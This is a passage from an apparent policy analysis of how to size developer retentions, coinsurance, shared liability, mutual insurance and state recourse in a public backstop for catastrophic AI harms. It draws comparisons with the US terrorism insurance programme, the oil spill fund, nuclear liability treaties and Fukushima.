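### Sizing by what the firm can lose

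If the aim is to preserve deterrence, the natural maximum for the retention is everything the developer and its owners have. Weil (2026) gives the main argument for this in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which is that the part of a court judgment above a company's liquidation value adds no deterrence. Money from others therefore doesn't weaken deterrence if it covers only losses beyond that point.

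Weil does not draw that conclusion about the retention. He wants developers to carry mandatory insurance for harms that private capital can cover, with enough cost-sharing to keep them exposed to loss. For larger harms, he suggests that all frontier developers share the cost or that the government pays. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal that comes closer to a retention equal to the firm's full worth. It would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage above what the responsible firm can pay, on the model of the state funds that step in when an insurer fails.

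A retention this large is difficult to collect. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff knowledge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that such assets may fetch little in a bankruptcy, and that employees in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. The owners of a $200 billion company could lose their whole stake while victims collected only a small part of that value. That prospect would still deter the owners, but someone else would have to pay victims the rest.

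The government might also rescue the company, which makes it harder to believe that the owners would lose everything, so a somewhat lower retention might be more credible. In the example, a $100 billion retention leaves the owners with half their company after the worst disaster and still preserves 76% of the expected payment.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would cap this liability well above what developers could pay from their own assets and require them to insure it. He expects premiums to be unaffordable without a cap.

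Trout adds that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. He thinks additional liability does little to increase spending on safety against very rare disasters, so developers would cut back on development instead. He offers the figure as an example, without data. The claim still matters for deciding how high to set the cap. Trout counts lower activity as a drawback of high liability, but someone who wants frontier development to slow down would count it as a benefit.

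Trout's later work suggests that the scheme is harder to apply to the largest companies. If commercial insurance ends at about $20 billion, no insurance requirement can raise a $200 billion company's ability to pay by more than a tenth. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout concludes, to his surprise, that insurers could do little about the judgment-proof problem at major developers. He sees more value in using insurers to correct overconfidence and to make competitors cooperate on safety. He recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophic risks.

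### The $500 million figure and what developers can pay

The best-known figure for an AI retention is $500 million. The CSIS paper took this figure and the size of its industry pool from an illustrative insurance tower drawn by Trout and colleagues, and it treats them as more precise than Trout and colleagues claimed. In their discussion of catastrophic losses, $500 million is the size of the insured layer for nuclear plants, and the low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that would strain private markets. Neither figure comes from a calculation of what would make an AI developer careful. The CSIS paper itself says the precise amounts matter less than having the industry pay before the government.

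The amounts matter for deterrence because $500 million is small for a leading developer. Anthropic has agreed to pay three times as much to settle a copyright case and has continued to train frontier models. The CSIS paper reports that the settlement money will come from the company's own balance sheet.

In mid-2025, Trout compared the developers' finances with a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would fail to pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, and Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, fell in between. Neither made a profit, so their survival would have depended on investors supplying more money after a disaster.

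These companies have grown so fast that the comparison is already out of date. In mid-2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion by Trout's estimate, and OpenAI expected $13 billion for the year. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. A $500 million retention equals less than two days of that combined revenue. Both companies spend heavily on computing, so much of the revenue isn't available to cover losses, but a loss of that size would no longer threaten either of them.

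A retention of $15 billion or $20 billion would be a serious loss for either company, and investors would notice it. It would be painful but bearable for Alphabet or Microsoft, so no single dollar figure puts the same pressure on every frontier developer.

### Ways to avoid the retention

A developer could insure its retention, paying a premium every year instead of a large sum after a disaster. As with other liability insurance, this preserves deterrence only if the premium reflects the developer's precautions.

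For now, the shortage of insurance limits this problem. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 60% of a $500 million retention but only 2% of a $15 billion one. It would probably pay less in a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure and harm from nuclear or radiological material. But Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses that use AI agents. If developers can buy similar amounts, a programme would have to ban insurance of the retention or accept it only from insurers that inspect the developer and adjust its premium.

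A captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself, needs different treatment. Microsoft, Meta and Google already have captives, and according to the CSIS paper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored forming them. If a developer pays its retention through a well-funded captive, little changes, because the money still belongs to the developer. But if the law requires outside insurance above the retention and lets a captive provide it, the developer has no independent insurer to question its view of the risk.

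Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive that insures only its parent company. He argues that such a captive would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence, and that it might accept a lower credit rating if the parent wanted to take more risk. He also worries that if the largest companies insured themselves, the remaining developers might not be able to find cover.

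A developer could also use its corporate structure to limit its losses. A parent worth $200 billion could place its riskiest model in a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets. Shareholders, including parent companies, generally do not owe a subsidiary's debts. Even if the subsidiary's legal retention were $15 billion, it could pay at most $1 billion, and the group's expected cost would fall from $95 million a year to $25 million. A programme could prevent this by applying the retention to the whole corporate group or by requiring a guarantee from the parent before the subsidiary trains a model.

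If the retention is fixed, the backstop also removes more deterrence as a developer grows. If the firm in the example doubles in value to $400 billion, its expected payment without a backstop rises from $420 million to $620 million a year, because it has more to lose in the worst disaster. With a fixed $15 billion retention, its expected payment stays at $95 million. The backstop therefore removes $525 million of deterrence a year, up from $325 million, even if the firm's models become no more dangerous.

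Adjusting for inflation would not fix this when a company's revenue can multiply within two years. Programmes do not always adjust even for inflation. Nuclear plants carried $60 million of private cover in 1957, which is well over $600 million in today's money, but they now carry $500 million. A retention set as a percentage of the developer's value would keep up better with its growth. At 7.5%, the retention would rise to $30 billion if the firm's value doubled, and the expected payment would rise to $170 million.

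### Would a high retention favour the largest companies?

A $15 billion retention would hardly affect a startup worth $5 billion if the law required no proof that it could pay, because the startup would lose everything in a large disaster with or without a programme. But a programme meant to collect the money would probably require such proof. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, think that policymakers may require developers to buy liability insurance or otherwise show that they can pay damages in proportion to the harm their systems could do. A startup that could do neither would have to leave the market to its larger competitors.

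Weil and colleagues point out that insurance lets firms too small to bear their own risks make uncertain investments in AI. A high uninsured retention removes that protection. Trout accepts that liability creates a barrier to new companies, but cites other scholars who expect the industry to become highly concentrated whatever the law does.

The usual reply is to scale the retention to the company's value. At 7.5%, the $5 billion startup would have a retention of $375 million, which it could pay. But a small company can train a dangerous model. If the startup created the same three risks as the large developer, it would expect to pay about $9 million a year, compared with the large developer's $95 million, even though the average harm would be the same $1,220 million. Founders and investors would therefore have a reason to move risky projects into small firms. A retention based on the hazard,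 as in rocket launches, would treat both companies alike but would again be too large for the startup.

Another reply is to require collateral, money the developer sets aside before anything goes wrong. This ensures that the retention can be paid whatever happens to the company's share price, and it stops the developer from avoiding the loss by using a thinly funded subsidiary. If investors expect a 10% return and the collateral earns 4% in government bonds, setting aside $15 billion would cost $900 million a year. The new model in the example earns $1 billion a year before accidents, so after the collateral and the expected payment of $95 million, it would be worth only $5 million a year to the developer. Requiring separate collateral for each dangerous model would therefore discourage scaling far more than the retention itself does. A single deposit covering the whole company would not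 discourage the next model, because its cost would be fixed. Under either arrangement, the developer would pay the $900 million however careful it was.

Such costs could slow or stop a company's work on a model. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, "that is the system working". Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls a complete halt caused by a lack of available insurance "a pyrrhic victory". These positions are compatible because a high price can indicate that a model is too dangerous to be worth building, while the absence of any price may mean only that insurers do not understand the risk.

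Small developers could also raise the collateral from outside investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how this would work with a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards covering the damage. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence.

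The bond would let a startup guarantee a payment far larger than its assets. But after a disaster the investors would lose the money and the developer would lose only its fees, so the bond is another way of insuring the retention. The bond would reward a careful developer only if investors could tell it was careful and accepted a lower fee. Trout and colleagues doubt that outsiders know enough about frontier AI companies to set those fees without expensive assessments. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

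## What does it add if the developer also pays a percentage above that?

With a retention alone, the developer has nothing more to lose once the damage passes $15 billion. Coinsurance also charges the developer a fixed percentage of all damage above that amount. At 10%, a $50 billion loss costs the developer $15 billion plus a tenth of the remaining $35 billion, or $18.5 billion, and a trillion-dollar loss costs it $113.5 billion.

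The table applies several percentages to the $200 billion developer. Its last two columns show what the developer would save each year from a safety measure that halves the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster and from one that halves its size to $500 billion. Either measure would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year.

| Terms | Developer's expected payment per year | Saving from halving the chance | Saving from halving the size |
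|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion retention only | $95 million | $7.5 million | nothing |
| With 10% coinsurance | $207.5 million | $56.75 million | $50 million |
| With 20% coinsurance | $308 million | $100 million | $88 million |
| With 30% coinsurance | $322 million | $100 million | $39.5 million |
| With 40% coinsurance | $336 million | $100 million | nothing |
| No backstop | $420 million | $100 million | nothing |

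A 10% share more than doubles the expected payment and makes preventing the worst disaster over seven times as valuable to the developer. A 20% share restores the developer's incentive to prevent that disaster, because the firm would again lose everything in it. The expected payment is still $112 million short, entirely because the developer would pay only $22 billion of the $50 billion loss.

A backstop with coinsurance can give a developer more reason to limit an enormous disaster than it would have with no backstop, because public money keeps the firm solvent and it still has assets to lose. In the last column, an uncovered developer gains nothing by halving the trillion-dollar loss, because either amount would bankrupt it. Under 10% coinsurance, it would owe $113.5 billion for the full loss and $63.5 billion for half of it, so halving the loss is worth $50 million a year to the developer.

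The backstop still weakens the developer's incentive to make losses smaller. Halving the $50 billion loss would save an uncovered developer $100 million a year, but it would save only $10 million under 10% coinsurance and $20 million under 20%.

Coinsurance also helps with the runaway agent, which the developer could stop at $20 billion of damage by giving up $500 million in sales. Under a 10% share, letting the damage reach $50 billion would cost the developer another $3 billion. Even a 2% share would cost it $600 million, so stopping the agent would still be cheaper.

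Coinsurance has a weaker effect on scaling. With 10% coinsurance, the developer would still expect to earn $792.5 million from the new model that brings in $1 billion a year before accidents, so it would build the model even though the expected result for society is a net loss.

### Why a higher percentage can be worse

The extra incentive lasts only while the developer can pay its share. With a retention R, a coinsurance share *a* and a firm worth A, the developer runs out of money when the loss reaches:

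R + (A − R)/*a*

A developer that pays 10% of losses above the deductible runs out of money when the loss reaches $1,865 billion. At 20%, it runs out at $940 billion, so a trillion-dollar loss takes everything it has. At 40%, it runs out at about $478 billion. It is then bankrupt whether the loss is $500 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no more reason to limit the damage than an uncovered firm. The measure that halves the worst loss is worth most to the developer, about $94 million a year, when the developer's share is just under 19%.

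Nobody could choose a share that precisely in practice, because it depends on the size of the worst possible loss and the developer's value afterwards. A disaster could drive away customers and lower that value before any payment was due. If the developer's value fell to $100 billion, the 10% share would exhaust it at a loss of $865 billion, and the measure would be worth only $36.5 million a year. Lawmakers would therefore need to base the percentage on the developer's likely value after a disaster.

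Small firms need much lower percentages. The startup worth $5 billion, with its $375 million retention, could pay its share of a trillion-dollar loss only if that share were below 0.5%. Charging a lower percentage on each successive layer of loss could keep more firms solvent, but it would weaken the incentive in each higher layer.

### The terrorism programme

The United States already has a catastrophe backstop with coinsurance. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and reimburses the insurers for part of the largest losses.

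According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack, the attack caused more than $5 million in insured losses, and the year's total from certified attacks exceeds $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the eligible kinds of commercial insurance. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the limit on combined payments by the government and insurers at $100 billion a year. Policyholders bear any losses beyond that.

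For example, an insurer with $10 billion of eligible premiums and $7 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $2 billion and $1 billion of the remaining $5 billion. The Treasury would pay the other $4 billion.

Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this protection. The Treasury Department estimates that insurers, excluding those owned by the companies they cover, earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025. Instead, the government recovers its money after an attack through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. How much it must recover depends on an industry-wide threshold, which the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts at $58.7 billion.

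Suppose an attack causes $50 billion in insured losses and the affected insurers have combined deductibles of $20 billion. The insurers pay $26 billion and the Treasury pays $24 billion. Because the whole loss is below the threshold, the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid, or $33.6 billion, which leaves it with a surplus.

If the loss were $100 billion and the deductibles $40 billion, the insurers would pay $52 billion and the Treasury $48 billion. The insurers' payments would be only $6.7 billion below the threshold, so the Treasury would have to recover $9.3 billion. It could choose to recover the rest through a surcharge of no more than 3% of premiums. Taxpayers are therefore most exposed in the largest disasters, which are the ones an AI backstop would exist to cover.

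Congress has moved more of the risk to insurers over time. A 2015 law gradually raised their coinsurance share from 15% to 20% and doubled the $100 million trigger. Insurers' deductibles also grow automatically with their premiums. An AI programme could likewise tie the deductible to the developer's revenue instead of its value. At 20%, a developer with $50 billion of revenue would have a $10 billion deductible.

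The programme is a poor guide to deterrence, though, because it covers insurers, who do not control whether terrorists attack. Paying a share of the loss can give an insurer a reason to charge more for a vulnerable building or to avoid insuring too many buildings in one place, but it does not deter the terrorists who cause the loss.

If Congress copied the programme for AI, as Stetler's proposal does in part, the developer's insurer would pay the 20%. To get the results in the table, the law would have to make the developer itself pay and restrict insurance of its share, as it would for the retention. The surcharge would also need to change, because otherwise every business that buys commercial insurance, including hospitals and shops, would help repay the Treasury for a disaster at an AI company.

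Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying a different part of the terrorism programme for AI disasters, its annual loss-estimation exercise. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and his co-authors report that the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Such estimates would help lawmakers choose a coinsurance share that developers could still pay, but would be much less useful for judging how likely each disaster is.

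Other proposals use this financial structure. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended a separate federal cyber insurance programme with a retention, coinsurance, a cap and a way for the government to recover its money.

The government has never certified an attack under the terrorism programme, so nobody knows whether it would collect the surcharges in full after a disaster. Congress designed the programme to last three years but still keeps renewing it. On December 8, 2026, the House passed a Senate-approved extension to 2034 and sent it to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

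### Northern Rock

Britain gave up a coinsurance rule in a crisis rather than enforce it. Until 2007 its deposit insurance scheme repaid all of the first £2,000 a saver held at a failed bank, but only 90% of the next £33,000. A saver with £20,000 would have lost £1,800. The 10% loss was meant to make people think before putting money in risky banks.

On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches the next morning. On September 17 the government promised to guarantee all existing deposits at the bank. On October 1 the regulator dropped the 10% share for every bank, so the scheme covered the first £35,000 in full.

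Ordinary savers could not judge Northern Rock's finances or change how it did business. Their only way to avoid a loss was to withdraw their money, which made the bank's position worse. An AI developer is a better candidate for coinsurance because it controls many of the precautions against a catastrophe. Voters would also feel less sympathy for it than for savers at a failing bank.

But a developer has creditors, customers and staff who could behave like the savers. Under 10% coinsurance, each further $100 billion of damage would cost the firm $10 billion, and lenders might demand their money back while engineers were still trying to contain the disaster. If hospitals or banks depended on the developer's models, a government might waive the developer's share to keep the service running. Letting the developer pay over many years would reduce this pressure, as the yearly limit on nuclear operators'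 contributions does, but it would also make the debt easier for a later government to forgive.

### Making rivals pay

A programme can also split the loss among developers. Suppose five equal firms share every loss above a $15 billion retention. The firm responsible for a loss pays 20% of the excess, as it would under 20% coinsurance, but its four rivals pay the other 80% instead of the state. In a pool of ten, it would pay only 10%, so its incentive to prevent losses weakens as the pool grows.

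Pooling gives rivals part of the responsible developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. In the example, halving the chance of the $50 billion loss is worth $100 million a year to an uncovered developer. In the pool of five, it is worth $44 million to the developer and $14 million to each rival. The total is still $100 million, but more than half of it goes to companies that do not control the model. The pool would make the developer as careful as before only if those companies could influence what it does.

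In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to avoid the dilution by having rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own ability to pay, so that "solvency functions as a kind of deductible." He also described this joint-liability scheme on Oxford's law blog. A formula based on inputs such as computing power and revenue would set each rival's share, with riskier firms paying more.

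In the example, the developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would lose its whole $200 billion. If its four rivals were equally large, each would owe a quarter of the remaining $800 billion, also $200 billion. Victims would receive full compensation, at least on paper, and each developer would have a strong interest in the others' safety.

Suppose each of the five firms could spend $300 million a year on the measure that halves its own chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. With ordinary liability and no backstop, a firm that adopted the measure would save only $100 million, and it would save nothing when its rivals adopted it. Under shared liability, each firm would save $100 million for every firm that adopted the measure, including itself. If all five did, each would spend $300 million and save $500 million.

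Yet each firm would do better still if the other four adopted the measure and it did not. It would save the $300 million cost and give up only $100 million in protection. Shared liability therefore makes a safety agreement worthwhile for the group, but each firm still has an incentive to break it. The firms would have to inspect one another and punish any that broke the agreement. They would also have to share the cost of the inspections, which each would prefer the others to pay.

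Friedman argues that worries about moral hazard could even help, since firms that expect a rival to become reckless have more reason to pressure it. For that pressure to work, they need evidence of what the rival is doing and a way to make it stop. The best evidence would come from the rival's unreleased models, test results and security systems, which are also what a competitor would most like to see.

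The largest disasters create another problem for the scheme. In the example, one company's failure would bankrupt all five, and a government that found it hard to let one developer fail would find it even harder to let all five fail. The state insurance funds on which Friedman bases his proposal avoid this by limiting how much a healthy insurer contributes each year. A similar limit for AI developers would make the promise more believable but leave victims or taxpayers to pay more of the losses.

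Friedman himself doubts that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before its rivals start paying. The developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company. If rivals started paying sooner, he would consider treating their money as a loan that the responsible developer must repay. That would restore some of its incentive, provided it survived and earned enough to repay them.

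His formula could make a rival owe more as it scales up. Suppose a disaster cost $600 billion, leaving $400 billion for four rivals to pay, and the formula divided that by computing power alone. If all four had the same amount, each would owe $100 billion. If one had doubled its computing power while the others' stayed the same, it would owe $160 billion. In the trillion-dollar disaster, scaling up would not change what a rival paid, because an equal share would already take everything it had.

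Antitrust law limits what the firms could agree to. US courts judge many agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman expects genuine agreements on safety practices and outside audits to pass this test, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An agreement to delay new models or train smaller ones would be much riskier, since competitors who agree to restrict what they sell look like a cartel. The agreements that would slow scaling most therefore most need an exemption. A broad exemption could also let the largest developers adopt audit rules that a new competitor could not afford to follow.

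Some cooperation has begun without shared liability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Companies can cooperate for other reasons, such as protecting the industry's reputation or avoiding stricter laws. Having money at stake would matter most when a member wanted to break a standard it had helped write.

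### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A mutual insurer owned by the developers could carry out inspections for all of them. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose one for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts cannot do this job well because they are slow and most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, where Trout works.

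A mutual addresses part of the free-rider problem because every member pays for the inspectors through its premium. The inspectors could also keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, and the mutual could charge a careless member more. Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms insure themselves through mutuals even though they compete for clients. He suggests that AI developers could do the same for their shared liability, with more cover for members that adopt more safety practices.

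*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. Members know their own industry and benefit directly when the mutual prevents losses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which spread better fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick.

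Franklin's mutual had advantages that an AI mutual would lack. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and they could see whether a house was brick. An AI mutual would have only a few members and no catastrophes to learn from. If it expelled one of five equal members, it would lose a fifth of its premiums, so a large developer could resist its demands. Members might also hesitate to condemn a rival's practice when they wanted to use it themselves.

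The mutual would also have difficulty covering such large losses. Five members each paying in $1 billion a year would need four years to collect $20 billion, before expenses. To cover a larger loss, the mutual would need reinsurance or the right to charge its members after a disaster. If it divided that charge equally, the responsible developer would pay only a fifth, which would again dilute its exposure to the loss. To avoid this, the mutual would have to charge the member that caused the loss more than the others.

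Premiums that ignored each firm's conduct would be worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund for this. Most of the fund's income comes from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a company cannot lower its contribution by taking more care. A charge based only on computing power would have the same weakness.

The liability rule also affects whether a mutual would try to raise the industry's standards. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. A single mutual that insured every frontier developer could therefore reduce its members' liability by keeping that standard low. It would help the worst members catch up, but might have little interest in research showing that all of them should do more. Under strict liability, the mutual would pay for the harm whatever the usual practice was, so it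 would have more reason to raise the standard.

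## Can the state pay victims first and recover the money from the developer?

Recourse is the state's right to recover from the developer what it has paid to victims. Coinsurance fixes the developer's share of a loss in advance, whereas under recourse that share depends on blame, which is decided after the disaster. The state pays victims quickly and then argues with the developer about blame, perhaps for years. If recourse works, a careless developer pays as much as it would have without a backstop, while a careful one pays only its retention.

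With a $15 billion retention, recourse after the $50 billion disaster would have seven steps:

1. An official certifies that the event qualifies for public money.
2. The developer pays the first $15 billion, and the state pays victims the other $35 billion.
3. The state takes over the victims' legal claims for the amount it has paid them, which lawyers call subrogation.
4. The state proves that the developer's model caused the harm and, if the law requires it, that the developer was at fault.
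5. A court orders the developer to pay, or the two sides settle.
6. The state collects the money from the developer's cash, property or later earnings.
7. If the developer goes bankrupt, the state shares what is left with the other creditors, according to their legal rank.

The state can fail at several of these steps. If it has a 75% chance of proving causation, a 60% chance of then proving fault and a two-thirds chance of then collecting, it has only a 30% chance of recovering the money. It may also choose not to pursue the developer, since a government that had tested the model and allowed its release might not want a trial about who should have noticed the danger.

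### What recourse adds, and what the state must prove

Recourse that succeeds 30% of the time would add $97.5 million a year to the example developer's expected payment. The $50 billion loss accounts for $42 million (30% of $35 billion, at a 0.4% chance). The trillion-dollar loss accounts for the other $55.5 million, an amount limited by the $185 billion the firm would have left for the state to take. The developer would expect to pay $192.5 million a year, compared with $95 million under the retention alone and $420 million without a backstop.

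A 30% coinsurance share would add much more ($227 million) because it would take the firm's entire value in every trillion-dollar disaster, rather than in three out of ten. But recourse does give the developer a reason to stop the runaway agent, since letting the damage grow from $20 billion to $50 billion would cost it an expected $9 billion, far more than the $500 million in sales it would lose by stopping the agent.

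The result depends heavily on what the state has to prove. The success rates below are invented and apply to a developer that skipped reasonable precautions.

| What the state must prove | Chance of full recovery | Added to the developer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Causation only | 100% | $325 million |
| Negligence | 30% | $97.5 million |
| Gross negligence | 5% | $16.25 million |
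| Wilful misconduct | 1% | $3.25 million |

Letting the state recover its money from a developer just because the developer caused the catastrophe would cancel the indemnity. If recovery always succeeded, the developer would pay up to its full worth, as it would with no programme, and the state would only have lent it that money. US insurance law generally bars an insurer from suing its own customer over the loss it insured, since the customer would otherwise have paid premiums for nothing. Victims would still gain, because the state would pay the $800 billion that the developer could not. Lawmakers who cared only about compensation and deterrence might therefore like this rule, which has the same effect as a $200 billion retention, but developers would have little reason to pay a fee for such cover.

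If only negligent developers face recourse, a developer can avoid the $97.5 million by meeting the legal standard. Suppose courts would find a developer negligent in either of the two large disasters if it had not adopted the safety measure that halves the chance of the trillion-dollar loss. Adopting the measure would save the developer $97.5 million in recourse and $7.5 million in retained losses, or $105 million a year. If the measure cost $150 million, the developer would refuse it unless the state's success rate rose to about 44%. Judicial mistakes would reduce the saving in recourse, to about $74 million if courts wrongly blamed a careful developer after one disaster in ten.

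Like an ordinary negligence rule, a negligence trigger does little about scaling, unless a court decides that training a model was itself careless.

If the state can recover its payments only by proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct, almost all developers will be protected from having to repay. A developer can avoid a finding of gross negligence by taking and documenting a few precautions, even if they fall well short of those worth taking. Proof of wilful misconduct usually depends on what managers knew, so that trigger can discourage a company from running tests that might have unwelcome results.

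### The oil fund and Deepwater Horizon

US law on oil spills already combines a limit on liability, a public fund and a right to recover the fund's payments from the responsible company. Victims must usually ask that company for money first. If it has not paid within 90 days, they can sue or apply to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*.

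A fund that pays victims takes over their claims. The U.S. Code's *Subrogation* section then requires the Attorney General to sue for the money if the cabinet secretary in charge asks. The government can claim interest, administrative costs and lawyers' fees on top of the compensation, which reduces what a company gains by delaying. Agencies may settle for less, but they need the Attorney General's written approval when more than $500,000 is at stake.

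The company's liability normally has a limit. For an offshore well, the limit is the full cost of removing the oil plus $75 million, before adjustment for inflation. The U.S. Code removes the limit if the company or its contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. The company is also liable without limit if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up.

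Breach of a rule is usually easier to prove than gross negligence, because the government doesn't have to show how careless the company was, only that the breach caused the spill. An AI programme could copy this trigger, but it would need detailed safety rules, which US federal law largely lacks for frontier models.

The largest test came in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Within two months, under pressure from the White House and before a court had decided whether the liability limit applied, the well's main owner, BP, agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. It later waived the limit. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, and in 2016 the company settled with the federal and state governments for $20.8 billion. BP has put its total costs, including the clean-up,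 fines and private claims, at about $65 billion.

Before the spill, BP was worth between $180 billion and $190 billion, close to the value of the developer in the example. Its survival suggests that a rich company can pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence that a state can pay victims first and recover the money later, because BP paid most victims itself. At the time, the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on one spill. The White House also had a strong argument for making BP pay while thousands of fishermen and hotel owners were waiting for money. If a backstop had already paid the victims, a president might find it harder to put the same pressure on an AI developer.

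The oil law has a gap that didn't show in BP's case because BP had enough money to pay. Shipowners must prove that they can pay up to their liability limit, and the government can detain or seize ships without that proof. But owners don't have to show that they could pay what they would owe if they lost the limit, so a thinly funded company could lose its limit and still pay little more than the guaranteed sum.

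### Nuclear recourse rules

The nuclear treaties make it hard for a plant's operator to recover the compensation it pays. The Paris Convention, reproduced in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Convention on Third Party Liability* (2004), makes the operator strictly liable and directs all claims to it or its insurer. The operator can recover the money only from an individual who meant to cause the damage, or from someone who agreed to pay in a contract. The Vienna Convention, which covers many countries outside the Paris group, follows the same principles, according to the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body.

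A supplementary treaty adds public money, and its rules on recovering that money have changed. The old text, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention of 31st January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2023), allowed national law to let the state recover public funds from an operator at fault. The text in force since January 2022, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022), omits that clause and gives states only the same narrow rights of recourse that the operator has.

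The same revision greatly increased the private layer below the public money. The old treaty required as little as 5 million special drawing rights (an international unit worth somewhat more than a dollar) in insurance or other private security. The minimum for an ordinary plant is now €700 million. In effect, the revision replaced an uncertain claim against careless operators with a much larger first layer that all operators must cover.

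India tried a broader right of recovery and then abandoned it. *Section 17 in The Civil Liability For Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (Indian Kanoon, 2010) let a nuclear operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose equipment had "patent or latent defects". The operator's own liability stopped at 15 billion rupees, less than $200 million, and the government was responsible for the rest.

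Suppliers saw this as open-ended liability. *SHANTI Act*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls it a key reason that foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. In December 2025 India's parliament passed a law that removes recourse for defective equipment but keeps it for deliberate damage and where a contract provides for it, according to PRS India's *Bill Summary*. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports that the government was still consulting on the detailed rules in August 2026.

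Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that India gave up an important safety incentive when it removed the clause, because suppliers had known they might have to pay. *Opening the Door to Nuclear Investment* (2026) defends the removal as a policy trade-off. No accident ever tested whether the clause made suppliers more careful. There is better evidence that it reduced construction, since companies held back from building reactors and a government that wanted more reactors removed it. An AI developer would be in the suppliers' position if a law made hospitals and banks pay for harm by the agents they deploy and then let them recover the money from the developer. Such a law might slow scaling, but a government that wanted faster scaling might then repeal it.

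### Fukushima

Three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit, and the company owed far more than it could pay. To keep TEPCO out of bankruptcy and make sure victims were compensated, the government created a public body that gives the company grants to pay their claims.

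The body obtains its money through government bonds. According to RNA News, the body repays the state from general contributions by TEPCO and other power companies, a special contribution by TEPCO alone, and any profit from selling its TEPCO shares. Companies that did not cause the accident therefore pay part of the cost.

By March 2026 TEPCO had received ¥11.5 trillion (about $72 billion), according to Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Allocation from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That is more than 11 times its market value of about ¥1 trillion. TEPCO expects the compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion.

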